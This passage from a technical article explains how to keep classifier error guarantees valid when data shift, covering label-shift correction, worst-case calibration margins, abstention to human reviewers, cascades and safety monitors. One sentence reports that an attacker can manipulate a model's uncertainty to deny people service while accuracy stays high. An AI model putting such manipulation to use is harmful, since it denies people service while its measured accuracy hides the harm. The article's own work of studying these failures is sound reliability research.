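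*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that this inversion can amplify small errors in the matrix. The problem is acute when dangers are rare. At the cost-based threshold of 0.10, the miss rate is 26% and the false positive rate is 1.12%. If the operator overestimates the false positive rate by only 0.07 percentage points, the estimated share falls from 0.1% to almost zero. With 10,000 new cases, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, which is larger than the share itself.

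*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses a method called expectation–maximisation (EM). The method starts from the old share, corrects each new case's probability with the odds formula, and takes the average corrected probability as the new share. It repeats the correction and averaging with each new share until the share stops changing.

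For example, suppose a detector gives only two calibrated scores, 0.8 and 0.2. In the old data, half the cases were dangerous, and each score went to half the cases. In the new data, only 30% score 0.8. The estimated share of dangerous cases falls from 50% to 38%, then 31%, then 26%, and eventually settles at about 17%. The formula from Lipton and colleagues gives the same answer, (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20).

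When a model gives many different scores, EM can use more information than a count of flagged cases provides, and Saerens and colleagues found it more accurate than the standard method of the time. But EM relies on the model's probabilities being right. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reports that EM does worse than the confusion-matrix method when applied naively. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that EM tends to do better in practice if the model is calibrated first, although the theory requires a kind of calibration that is hard to guarantee.

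Podkopaev and Ramdas also show that weighted calibration keeps the failure rate within its limit for any sample size if the ratios of new to old class shares are known. If the ratios are estimated, the guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. In an experiment on wine quality, they changed the shares of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. The corrected method came close to its target with the true ratios and did slightly worse with estimated ones.

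The corrected probabilities can also be less accurate than the old ones. The bound in the same paper allows errors in the old probabilities to grow by a factor of up to twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. When the dangerous share falls from 1% to 0.1%, this factor is about 20, not counting errors in the estimated share.

### Separate thresholds for known conditions

If a system can detect its site, device or weather before it decides, the operator can calibrate a threshold for each condition. The guarantee within each condition then holds even if some conditions become more common and others less. If the delivery company had set separate day and night thresholds from the start, it could have moved its work to the night without using weights.

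*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets limits on errors in the commands that language models send to other software, shows that under a single threshold, a group's failure rate can be as high as the overall limit divided by the group's share of cases. With an overall limit of 1%, a group with 5% of the cases could fail 20% of the time. If the group has its own threshold, its expected failure rate after a shift is at most its limit plus the total variation distance between its old and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If it is 3 percentage points, a group with a 1% limit has an expected failure rate of at most 4%, but an operator without new outcomes can't measure the distance directly.

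Separate thresholds help most when the score ranks cases well in every condition but its values differ between conditions. This appeared to be the case for two of the three scanners in the Swiss mammography study.

Setting a separate threshold for each condition divides the calibration data, because each condition needs enough cases of its own, just as each subgroup does. An operator can reduce this burden by setting separate thresholds only for conditions in which the scores differ. A new condition, such as a scanner that nobody has calibrated, has no threshold of its own. The most cautious existing threshold is a reasonable stopgap, but it may not be cautious enough.

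Another approach is to make the scores themselves comparable. *Leveraging Shared Feature Representation in Cross-Domain Alignment of Decision Thresholds* (2025) does this for health records. The method learns a common representation of data from the original hospital and a new one, using patients from the new hospital whose outcomes aren't known. This brings the two hospitals' scores closer together. The paper reports better-aligned thresholds on several clinical tasks and derives bounds on the calibration error. Alignment makes sense if the hospitals record the same illnesses differently, but if one has sicker patients, it could remove a real difference in risk.

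### When the diagnosis is wrong

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest using the direction of cause and effect to choose between the corrections. Covariate shift is plausible when the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the new share is 17% under label shift, and a score of 0.8 now means a probability of about 0.44. Under covariate shift, the old probabilities are still correct, so the new share is 38%. EM's first estimate is also 38%, so every later step makes the estimate worse.

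A change in the sensor can be more dangerous. Suppose that in the screening example the dangerous share stays at 1%, but a new sensor lowers all scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At the cost-based threshold of 0.10, alarms fall from 185 to 119 per 10,000 cases. An operator who assumes label shift puts 119 alarms into the formula, concludes that the dangerous share has fallen to 0.1%, and raises the threshold to 0.53:

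| Situation | Misses, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Old sensor, original threshold | 26 | 111 |
| New sensor, original threshold | 35 | 54 |
| New sensor, threshold "corrected" for label shift | 66 | 4 |
| New sensor, threshold lowered to match the scores | 26 | 111 |

With the correction, the new sensor causes almost twice as many misses as it would have without it. The operator would also see very few false alarms afterwards, so the mistake would look like a success.

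Checking a few alarms before changing the threshold would usually expose this mistake. If the dangerous share had fallen to 0.1%, only about 6% of the 119 alarms would be real. With the new sensor, about 54% are real. In a sample of 20 alarms, about one would be real in the first case and about eleven in the second.

*Hierarchical biomarker thresholding* (Debeaupuis, 2025) offers a more general way to separate the causes when a medical threshold is reused at another hospital. It bounds the added harm from errors using the change in the share of sick patients and the changes in the miss rate and false positive rate at that threshold. Differences between the hospitals that affect only scores far from the threshold don't change the bound. Measuring these changes requires patients with known outcomes at the new hospital. Debeaupuis treats each patient, rather than each cell or image patch, as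 an independent case.

Alarms alone are not enough to tell all of these changes apart. They show how many dangerous cases the system catches, which is the number of dangerous cases times the fraction of them it catches. With the new sensor, it catches 65 per 10,000 cases. That could mean 100 dangerous cases with 35 missed, or 88 with 23 missed. To find out which, the operator has to check some of the cases the system accepted.

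## Adding a margin for changes that cannot be specified

The corrections in the previous section require the operator to know what kind of change has happened. An operator who doesn't know can still assume that the new conditions are not too different from the old ones. In worst-case calibration, the operator defines a set of distributions close to that of the calibration data, then picks the highest threshold that keeps the failure rate within the limit for every distribution in the set. The guarantee holds if the new distribution is in that set.

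### The total variation bound

The simplest set contains every distribution within a total variation distance d of the calibration data. The probability of any event, including a miss at a fixed threshold, can then rise by at most d. The average of any loss between 0 and 1 can also rise by at most d, because it equals the probability that the loss exceeds u, averaged over all u from 0 to 1, and each of these probabilities can rise by at most d.

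To meet a 5% limit when the distance is 0.03, the operator therefore calibrates at 2%. A smaller margin would not cover the worst case, in which 3% of the cases change from caught to missed. With the bell curves from the screening example, reducing the miss rate from 5% to 2% raises the false positive rate from 10% to about 19%. Conformal risk control also needs at least 49 dangerous calibration cases instead of 19. If the distance is as large as the limit, the operator has to flag everything.

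For a limit on the miss rate, only the distance between the scores of old and new dangerous cases matters. Label shift leaves this distance at zero, but a new sensor that lowers all scores by a quarter of a standard deviation raises it to 0.10, twice the 5% limit. The miss rate at the old threshold would rise only from 5% to about 8%, so the bound is valid here but very pessimistic.

### Limiting how common each kind of case can become

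In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) measure change with an f-divergence. To compute it, they divide each case's new frequency by its old one, apply a convex function f that is zero when this ratio is 1, and average the results over the old data. Using f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

Suppose that the failure rate is b on the old data and a on the new. The smallest change that could cause this makes all failures more common by the same factor, a/b, and all successes less common by the same factor, (1 − a)/(1 − b). Its chi-square divergence is (a − b)² / [2b(1 − b)]. If the divergence is at most r, the new failure rate is therefore at most

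b + √[2r·b(1 − b)].

The operator calibrates at the largest b for which this stays within the limit. (The 2020 text gives this formula for f(t) = (t − 1)², but it holds for f(t) = (t − 1)²/2.) For other choices of f, the operator can find b with a quick numerical search.

The table compares three assumptions about the dangerous cases. The last is that no kind of case becomes more than twice as common, so the failure rate can at most double.

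| Limit | Calibrate at, if total variation distance ≤ 0.03 | Calibrate at, if chi-square divergence ≤ 0.01 | Calibrate at, if no kind of case more than doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 1% | flag everything | 0.27% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | flag everything | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The chi-square set includes distributions at a total variation distance of up to 0.07, yet at a 5% limit it requires a smaller margin than the set of all distributions within a distance of 0.03. Rare failures can't become common unless their probability rises by a very large factor, which the chi-square divergence penalises heavily. A usable threshold can therefore still exist at strict limits, although calibrating at 0.005% takes about 22,000 dangerous cases.

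However large r is, the set leaves out anything that could not occur under the old conditions, such as snow on the delivery robots' routes.

### Small movements everywhere and large changes in a few cases

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows for two kinds of change in unseen inputs. Every score may move by up to s, and a share d of the cases may change in any way. To keep misses below a limit α, the operator calibrates at α − d and then lowers the threshold by s. Setting s to zero leaves only the second kind of change, which gives the total variation set.

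This margin handles the new sensor much better. With a 5% limit, s at a quarter of a standard deviation and d at zero, it raises the false positive rate from 10% to about 15%, while the total variation margin would force the system to flag everything. If d reaches the limit, this margin also forces the system to flag everything.

An engineer may know how much noise a camera adds to each pixel but not how much that noise changes the score. In theory, the engineer can set the margin by multiplying the noise by the score's maximum sensitivity across all inputs, but Aolaritei and colleagues found that this makes the margin needlessly large. They multiplied the noise by 2 instead, which worked in their tests but comes with no guarantee.

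Aolaritei and colleagues also tried the method on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. The model listed possible labels for each photograph, and the right one had to be on the list at least 90% of the time. With suitable values of s and d, lists of about seven labels out of 182 met this target. But they found these values by trying many combinations on the new photographs, and they leave estimating them automatically to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses both f-divergence and Lévy-Prokhorov margins for safe planning.

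### Data that drift over time

Sometimes the calibration data come from changing conditions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, usually higher for more recent cases. The new case has a weight of 1 and counts as a failure, as in conformal risk control. Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, these weights are fixed in advance and need no estimate of the change.

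If wᵢ is the weight of case i, the miss rate exceeds the limit by at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of data and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two cases. According to *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the weights do not weaken the guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable after all, because every dᵢ is then zero.

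Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each new case, and each case has 99% of the weight of the one after it. The bound is then 2 percentage points, so an operator with a 5% limit should calibrate at 3%. With equal weights on the last 1,000 cases, the bound would be about 10 points. After a sudden change, the weighted bound takes about 300 new cases to fall to 5 points. However, the new case always has at least 1% of the total weight, so an operator using these weights cannot achieve a limit below 1%.

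In one experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted a range for the amount of electricity transferred between two Australian states, with a target failure rate of 10%. The actual rate was 14.8% with equal weights and 11.0% with the weights in the example. When the model itself also gave more weight to recent data, the failure rate was 10.7% and the ranges were narrower than with equal weights. Better predictions can therefore offset some of the width that extra caution adds to the ranges.

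### The worst of several known groups

If only the mix of known groups changes, the operator can calibrate a threshold for each group and use the lowest one everywhere. The overall miss rate is an average of the groups' miss rates, so if every group meets the limit, any mixture does too. For the delivery robots, a 5% limit allows at most 44 misses among the 900 day cases and 4 among the 100 night cases. The lower of the two thresholds meets the limit whatever share of deliveries happens at night.

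Setting one threshold to suit the hardest group requires no estimate of the new mix of groups, and the system doesn't have to identify the group before it decides. But the system is then as cautious with every group as it is with the hardest one. In the Swiss mammography study, the threshold was 16 for the Philips scanner and 37 for the Siemens scanner, so using 16 for both would flag many more healthy women screened on the Siemens scanner. If the system can identify the group, separate thresholds avoid these extra false alarms. Neither approach covers a group that is missing from the calibration data.

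### How large the set should be

All of these methods except the last require a size for the set, and calibration data alone can't determine that size. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question.

Past changes are the most direct evidence of how large the margin should be. An operator with several years of labelled data can calibrate on one year, apply the threshold to the next and record how far the failure rate rises. This is easier than measuring a distance between distributions and closer to what the operator cares about. But one past change isn't enough to tell whether the next will raise the rate by the same amount or by the same factor. In Patel and Jung's tests, the move from clear weather to rain raised the detector's failure rate per scan from 9% to 17%. An operator who expects another rise of eight percentage points can't meet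 a 5% limit at all, whereas one who expects the rate to nearly double again can calibrate at a little over 2.5%.

Testing a threshold at sites not used to calibrate it helps show how it will perform at new ones. Suppose an operator applies one threshold at ten such sites. If the next site is exchangeable with these ten, the chance that its failure rate is the highest of the eleven is 1/11, or about 9%, assuming no ties. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 19 sites. Leaving each site out of the calibration in turn makes better use of the data, but the thresholds then vary slightly, so the calculation is only approximate.

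When there are no separate sites, Cauchois and colleagues look for the worst parts of the calibration data. They pick random directions in the space of inputs and, along each one, find the slice with the highest failure rate that contains at least a set share of the cases, such as a third. They then adjust the threshold until the limit holds in the worst slice for most directions, such as 95% of them. They reason that future data may differ from today's average as much as parts of today's data already do.

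Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on new images that other researchers had collected by following the original procedures for two well-known benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Standard calibration left out the right label 12% of the time instead of the intended 5% on CIFAR-10, and 20% instead of 10% on ImageNet. Their method reduced these failures on both benchmarks without making the lists of labels much longer. It assumes that future data will resemble the worst slices, which is plausible for repeated data collection but less so for a new sensor.

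Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. The two Lévy-Prokhorov allowances are probably the easiest to judge, because an engineer may know a sensor's tolerance and a manager may know that at most 2% of orders will come from a new market. Few people could say whether a chi-square divergence of 0.01 or 0.05 is more realistic.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of known hazards. This comparison may miss a hazard from a biological family that is not on the lists. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combined the comparison with two scores based on a protein's public description. One is the judgement of five language models, and the other is the description's similarity to descriptions of known toxins.

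The dataset contained 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins. Hasan held out each of ten families in turn and used 51 to 58 toxins from the remaining data to set a threshold with conformal risk control at 5%. The system missed none of the 138 held-out toxins and flagged only one of 276 harmless proteins. When the score used only sequence similarity, it could not separate toxins from harmless proteins, and the threshold fell so low that the system flagged every harmless protein.

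The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Hasan estimated total variation distances of 0.19 to 0.44 between the calibration and test scores and added them to the 5%, giving an upper bound of 24% to 49% on the expected miss rate. Worst-case calibration would instead subtract the distance from the limit before setting the threshold, so with a 5% limit it would flag every order. Even for the family with the smallest distance, it could not meet a limit below about 21% without flagging every order.

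The distances are also uncertain. Hasan estimated them by comparing histograms of the scores, and notes that this gives an approximation, not an upper bound. The largest distance comes from the family with the fewest test cases, 15, and the smallest from the family with the most, 87. If scores were spread evenly over ten bins, 15 cases drawn from that distribution would still appear about 0.3 away from it on average. Chance may therefore explain a good part of the measured distances.

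The record of no misses is also less reassuring than it looks. For the family with five toxins, the true miss rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The families were probably not entirely new to the language models, whose training data may have described them. Hasan also acknowledges that the models' instructions included some toxins from the database as examples.

Hasan concludes that the main obstacle to certifying low miss rates is the amount of calibration data, because a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 toxins. This holds for the part of the bound that depends on sample size. But more toxins from familiar families would not reduce the distance to a new family, and at the measured distances the ceiling would still be 19% to 44%.

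### Too small to trust or too large to use

These figures support a general objection to margins. A distance of 0.03 leaves a usable threshold, but the real change could be larger. The distances measured between protein families are more realistic for an unfamiliar hazard, but they leave no usable threshold at a 5% limit.

A margin helps even when it is too small. If an operator calibrates at 2% and the real distance is 0.05, the failure rate is at most 7%, compared with at most 10% without the margin. Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar result for f-divergences. An operator who can tolerate slightly exceeding the limit therefore doesn't need to know the distance exactly.

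Another response is to cover a smaller set of changes that leaves out implausible ones. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the f-divergence method for failing to separate changes in the inputs from changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The operator can often measure changes in the inputs and correct for them with weights, so the margin only has to cover the other kind. Measuring distances on scores instead of raw inputs also helps because, as Barber and colleagues point out, many changes in the inputs don't affect the model's errors.

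These replies work reasonably well for limits of a few percent and for changes that resemble earlier ones, but they do little for very strict limits. The obstacle detector from the earlier example is allowed to miss only one obstacle in 50,000, so a total variation margin would require showing that the distance is below 0.00002. Ruling out a larger change would take about 150,000 labelled obstacles from the new conditions, and an operator who had those could use them to recalibrate instead.

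## Handing uncertain cases to people, and what caution costs

When a safety margin leaves no usable threshold, the system flags every case for people to handle. Most systems run between that extreme and full automation. In selective classification, the system decides the cases that score at or below the threshold and passes the rest to a person. Chow's rule gives the threshold if the operator can put a number on the burden of each handover. Otherwise, the operator can compare the error rate among the cases the system decides with the automation rate, the share of all cases it decides.

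In the screening example, the system treats accepted cases as harmless, so its errors are the dangerous cases it accepts:

| Threshold | Automation rate | Errors among accepted cases | Cases for people, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 98.3% | 27 of 9,828 (0.27%) | 172 |
| As in the example | 94.2% | 10 of 9,415 (0.11%) | 585 |
| Lower | 89.2% | 5 of 8,915 (0.06%) | 1,085 |
| Lowest | 79.2% | 2 of 7,922 (0.03%) | 2,078 |

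These error rates look tiny because most of the cases counted are harmless. A system that accepted every case would have an error rate of only 1%, so it would meet a 1% limit on errors among accepted cases without any screening.

### Guaranteeing the error rate among accepted cases

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for finding a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a limit. The operator sorts the calibration cases by score and tries a threshold in the middle. If an upper confidence bound on the error rate is below the limit, the operator next tries a threshold that accepts more cases, and otherwise one that accepts fewer. Each try halves the range left to search, so with m calibration cases the search takes about log₂ m steps.

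Each bound may be wrong with probability δ divided by the number of steps, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. The operator can safely use the least cautious threshold that passed if new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. On ImageNet, the model answered for almost 60% of the test images, and the procedure guaranteed with 99.9% probability that, when the model answered, the right label would be missing from its five best guesses at most 2% of the time.

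Dividing δ makes each test stricter. With 1,000 calibration cases there are ten steps, so δ = 0.05 leaves 0.005 for each. If a threshold accepts 600 of the cases and the error limit is 2%, it passes with at most 3 errors, whereas a single test at δ = 0.05 would allow 6.

Learn then Test avoids the division, but here it can stop too early if the operator starts with the strictest thresholds. Those thresholds accept the fewest cases, and a threshold that accepts fewer than 149 can't pass a 2% limit even if none of the accepted cases are errors.

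### Why real systems fall short of the best curve

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80% of cases. If its score ranked every right answer ahead of every wrong one, it could automate 80% of cases without errors. If it automated 90% of cases, its error rate on those cases would be 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as a benchmark and trace the gap between it and real systems to five sources:

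- some cases are ambiguous, so even the best possible model would get them wrong;
- the model is too simple to learn the right answer where one exists;
- the score puts some wrong answers ahead of right ones;
- small samples make the threshold and the measured accuracy imprecise;
- training stops short of the best model, or conditions change.

Reaching the benchmark requires recognising every error in advance, which no system can do when cases are truly ambiguous. Part of the gap therefore does not reflect the quality of the score.

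Developers often try to improve abstention by recalibrating the model's probabilities, but this doesn't change the curve unless it changes the order of the cases. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two classes. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on images, it made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because disagreement among the networks helped identify errors that a single network had made with high confidence.

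They also suggest training a second model to predict where the first one will be wrong. If the second model predicts these errors better than the first model's own confidence score does, that score can still be improved.

The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot distorted the test images more severely, and it also appeared when they tested a cancer detector on images from another hospital. So after a shift, the system may answer as many cases with high confidence as before but get more of them wrong.

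### A second threshold for unfamiliar inputs

A model can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Many systems therefore add an out-of-distribution detector, which calculates a second score, such as the distance from a new input to the most similar training examples. They hand a case to a person if either this score or the model's confidence crosses its threshold. An operator can set the detector's threshold using only familiar inputs.

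Two thresholds produce more false alarms than one. If each flags 5% of harmless cases and their errors are independent, together they flag 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, each can flag only about 2.5%, so each misses more of the cases it was meant to catch.

A classifier can also be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compared two detectors on ordinary images and copies with altered brightness. According to their figures, one detector rejected about 23% of the images the classifier got wrong and 23% of those it got right, so it was no better than rejecting images at random. The other caught 57% of the errors but also rejected 45% of the correct answers.

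### Conservative classifiers

A conservative classifier rejects inputs that are much more common in deployment than they were in training. The operator knows the average loss on the old data but not which inputs caused it, so in the worst case the whole loss came from inputs that have since become common.

Let p(x) be the old frequency of input x and p′(x) its new frequency. The system decides the case itself with probability

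min(1, d·p(x)/p′(x)),

and hands it over otherwise. The expected loss from automated decisions is then at most d times the old average loss, wherever the old losses occurred. The reason is that the system now decides input x with a total frequency of at most d·p(x).

Suppose night deliveries rise from 10% to 91% of the delivery company's total. With d = 1, the system handles every day delivery but only 11% of night deliveries, so its automation rate is 19%. If all the losses before the change happened at night, the average loss stays the same.

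The best d depends on the loss from handing over a delivery. If each handover adds a loss of five times the old average, d = 0.1 gives the lowest worst-case total, automating the day deliveries and almost none at night. If each handover adds twelve times the old average, the best choice is to automate everything, even though the worst-case loss is then 9.1 times the old average.

The rule needs an accurate forecast of how common each input will be. It also depends on which features the inputs include. If they include the date, every new case lies outside the old data and the system rejects them all. The rule randomly accepts a few of even the most suspicious inputs, as long as they occurred in the old data. This is optimal for minimizing average loss but hard to justify if a single failure would be a disaster. The rule also assumes that the system's decisions do not affect which inputs arrive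 later.

### Limits on detecting the unknown

No detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input without handing almost everything over to people. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs could miss every new input if they all resemble the ones it accepts. Testing it on snow scenes shows how well it detects snow, but not how it will respond to a new type of vehicle.

Even when the new inputs have a known distribution, overlap with the old one limits what is possible. A detector flags familiar inputs with probability f and unfamiliar ones with probability 1 − m. The difference between these probabilities can't exceed the total variation distance D between the two distributions, so

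m + f ≥ 1 − D.

If D is 0.8 and the detector may flag at most 5% of familiar inputs, it will miss at least 15% of unfamiliar ones, no matter how much data its developers have.

A low frequency in the old data is also an ambiguous warning because it depends on how the inputs are measured. If speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 10, none is rarer than any other. But if a developer records the square of the speed, the values cluster near 0 and thin out toward 100, so fast vehicles look unusual. The ratio of new to old frequency, which conservative classifiers use, avoids this problem because the change of scale cancels out.

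### Abstention across changing conditions

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as what a bank customer might want. The system calculates the risk of error from the model's probabilities and other signals, then uses Learn then Test to set a threshold for each known condition. It applies the stricter of two certified thresholds to unfamiliar inputs.

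They ran three versions each of a smaller and a larger model under nine new conditions, which gives 27 tests per model. The limit on errors among answered cases was 10%, with δ = 0.1:

| Method | Smaller model: automation rate | Smaller model: tests over limit | Larger model: automation rate | Larger model: tests over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
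| Conformal prediction sets | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |
| Full system | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| Stricter threshold for every input | 33% | 3 | 53% | 2 |

The first method also used Learn then Test, so certifying a threshold was not enough to keep errors within the limit under new conditions. The conformal sets control how often the right option is missing from a list, which is a different error rate. The last method had the fewest failures, but Saeed and colleagues thought of it after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation.

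Recognising new conditions helped little, because distance from familiar inputs was little or no better than chance at ranking errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. The detector did not detect the change because the text of the question was the same, and the full system abstained on only about 40% of these cases.

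At a 5% error limit, the full system answered none of the smaller model's new cases and 1.4% of the larger model's. It stayed within the limit only because it answered almost nothing. The certification data had about 400 cases, too few to show an error rate below 5% unless the observed rate was below about 2% to 3%.

More data would not solve the whole problem. On two tasks with many options, the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of the 5% of answers it was most confident in. No useful threshold on such a confidence score can keep errors within a 10% limit, so either the model has to improve or people have to do the work.

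### How many alarms people can check

Handing uncertain cases to people can save a great deal of work when the threshold suits the conditions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the number of readings by 44% in a randomised trial of breast screening. When conditions change, however, the workload can rise faster than an organisation can hire.

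Suppose the screening system receives its 10,000 cases every day and produces 585 alarms, and eight people can each check 80 alarms a day, or 640 in total. A shift then raises the scores of harmless cases and doubles the alarms to 1,170, of which still only 90 are real. The backlog grows by 530 alarms a day. After five days, it contains 2,650 alarms, and a new alarm waits about four days to be checked. If the number of alarms then returns to normal, the team can check only 55 more alarms a day than arrive, so it needs about 48 days to catch up.

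If a danger has to be dealt with on the same day, the order of the queue matters:

| Situation | Dangerous cases checked that day, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Before the shift | 90 |
| After the shift, 640 alarms checked at random | 49 |
| After the shift, 640 highest scores checked first | 82 |

The detector's own miss rate is 10% in every row. Checking alarms at random raises the miss rate of the whole process to 51%, which anyone measuring only the detector would overlook. Checking the highest scores first works much better, but it amounts to raising the threshold. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers therefore cannot also promise a fixed miss rate.

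Spare review capacity is the obvious protection, although it looks wasteful in normal times. The company could also decide in advance what happens to alarms that nobody can check. Blocking all the flagged cases protects against the danger but also blocks harmless users because of the shift, while releasing them spares those users but lets dangerous cases through.

Handing a case to a human reviewer can also harm the person waiting for a decision. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A low error rate on the cases the model decides itself is therefore not evidence that it hands over the right cases.

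### Alarm fatigue and sepsis alerts

People who see many false alarms may stop responding, so a lower threshold can make a system less safe. In the screening example, suppose a lower threshold raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. The detector then catches 95 dangers instead of 90, but total alarms rise from 585 to 1,085. If reviewers act on 95% of real alarms at the first threshold, they stop about 86 dangers. If they act on less than 90% at the second threshold, they stop fewer dangers than before.

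Hospital sepsis alerts can produce far more false alarms than real ones. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of a widely used alert from the software company Epic, covering more than 38,000 hospital stays. Per 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The alert went off for about 180 patients, of whom only 22 had sepsis, and missed the other 44, two thirds of the cases. Staff therefore had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A different threshold would not have fixed this, because the AUROC was only 0.63.

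These figures measure how often the alert was right, not how often staff ignored it. To measure alert fatigue directly, a hospital would have to record how staff respond to each alert, then compare their responses to equally serious cases in weeks with few false alarms and weeks with many. Without that comparison, a low response rate could also mean that staff are correctly dismissing false alarms.

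### Cheap screens and costly checks

A cascade reduces the load on people by putting a second check between them and the detector. Suppose the detector uses the lowest threshold in the example, with a 2% miss rate and a 20% false positive rate. It passes 98 of 100 dangerous cases and 1,980 harmless ones to a slower check, which misses 5% of dangerous cases and flags 2% of harmless ones.

If the errors are independent, 93 dangerous cases and 40 harmless ones remain, so 70% of the final alarms are real. The combined miss rate is 7%, slightly less than the sum of the miss rates for the screen and the check. The combined false positive rate is 0.4%, the product of their individual rates. If the check costs 50 times as much as the screen, the cascade costs less than a quarter as much as checking every case.

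This calculation assumes that the two stages make errors independently. If they tend to flag the same harmless cases, even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the number of false alarms from 40 to 95. In the worst case, the screen wrongly flags every harmless case that the check would also wrongly flag. There are then 198 false alarms, and only about a third of all alarms are real.

The effect of overlapping misses depends on how the stages are connected. Overlap reduces the total when both stages must flag a case, because a danger that both miss counts only once, but it increases the total when either stage can raise the alarm. In the latter arrangement, two detectors with miss rates of 10% and 5% would together miss 0.5% of dangers if their misses were independent, but about 2.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.3.

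The two stages' errors are likely to be correlated when both stages use the same blurred image or learned from similar data. Correlated errors also limit how much cascades of language models can help, where a cheap model passes uncertain cases to an expensive one. Saeed and colleagues cite work by Rao and Callison-Burch showing that cheap and expensive models used as judges make errors on the same items. A human reviewer who sees the first model's answer may also copy its mistakes.

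The operator should set the second threshold using cases that the first stage has passed on. In the example, 4.7% of those cases are dangerous, compared with 1% of all cases, and the harmless ones among them are unusually hard to recognise. A threshold chosen on ordinary cases can therefore fail at the second stage even if conditions have not changed.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

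Error rates don't show what an alarm does to the rest of the system. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for a monitor that can interrupt a model:

- safety gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it;
- residual hazard is the safety of a system with a perfect model minus the safety of the monitored system;
- availability cost is the useful work done without the monitor minus the work done with it.

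The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the screening example, suppose every dangerous case does one unit of harm and every false alarm loses one unit of work. Then, per 10,000 cases, the safety gain is 90, the residual hazard is 10 and the availability cost is 495.

When a system acts over time, the measures can differ greatly from error rates. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They disturbed the camera images in various ways over 53 runs. A monitor stopped the car when the images lost contrast or when detections appeared implausibly.

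Measured image by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by only 6.5%. Its results over whole runs were much worse. Without the monitor, 15% of runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these accidents. It also cut the car's driving time by 80%, because each run ended at the first emergency stop. Even with a 1% chance of a false stop per image, a car would have only an 11% chance of completing a run of 220 images. A car that could resume driving would lose less time, and the accident figures are based on only about eight accidents. Still, an operator who had seen only the per-image results would have badly misjudged the monitor.

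Stopping or handing over can also be unsafe. In another test, a drone that had lost track of its position had to choose a landing zone from a camera image. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a good zone could therefore make the landing more dangerous, and the safety gain was sometimes negative.

A threshold for abstention thus depends on the risks of both the fallback and the model's answer. A driver who has to take over within a second, or a reviewer with a four-day queue, may be a worse choice than an uncertain model. Guerin and colleagues warn that the three measures apply only to a particular model and set of conditions. Estimating them again after conditions change requires cases with known correct answers, which abstention alone does not supply.

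## Updating the threshold from observed outcomes

Some operators, such as the parcel company in the first section or an electricity company that compares yesterday's demand forecast with its meter readings, learn the correct answer soon after each decision. They can adjust a threshold based on its past failures, without knowing how or why conditions changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave the standard rule. The operator keeps a working level a, the failure rate at which it calibrates the threshold on recent cases. The level usually starts at the limit α. After each case it changes to

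aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

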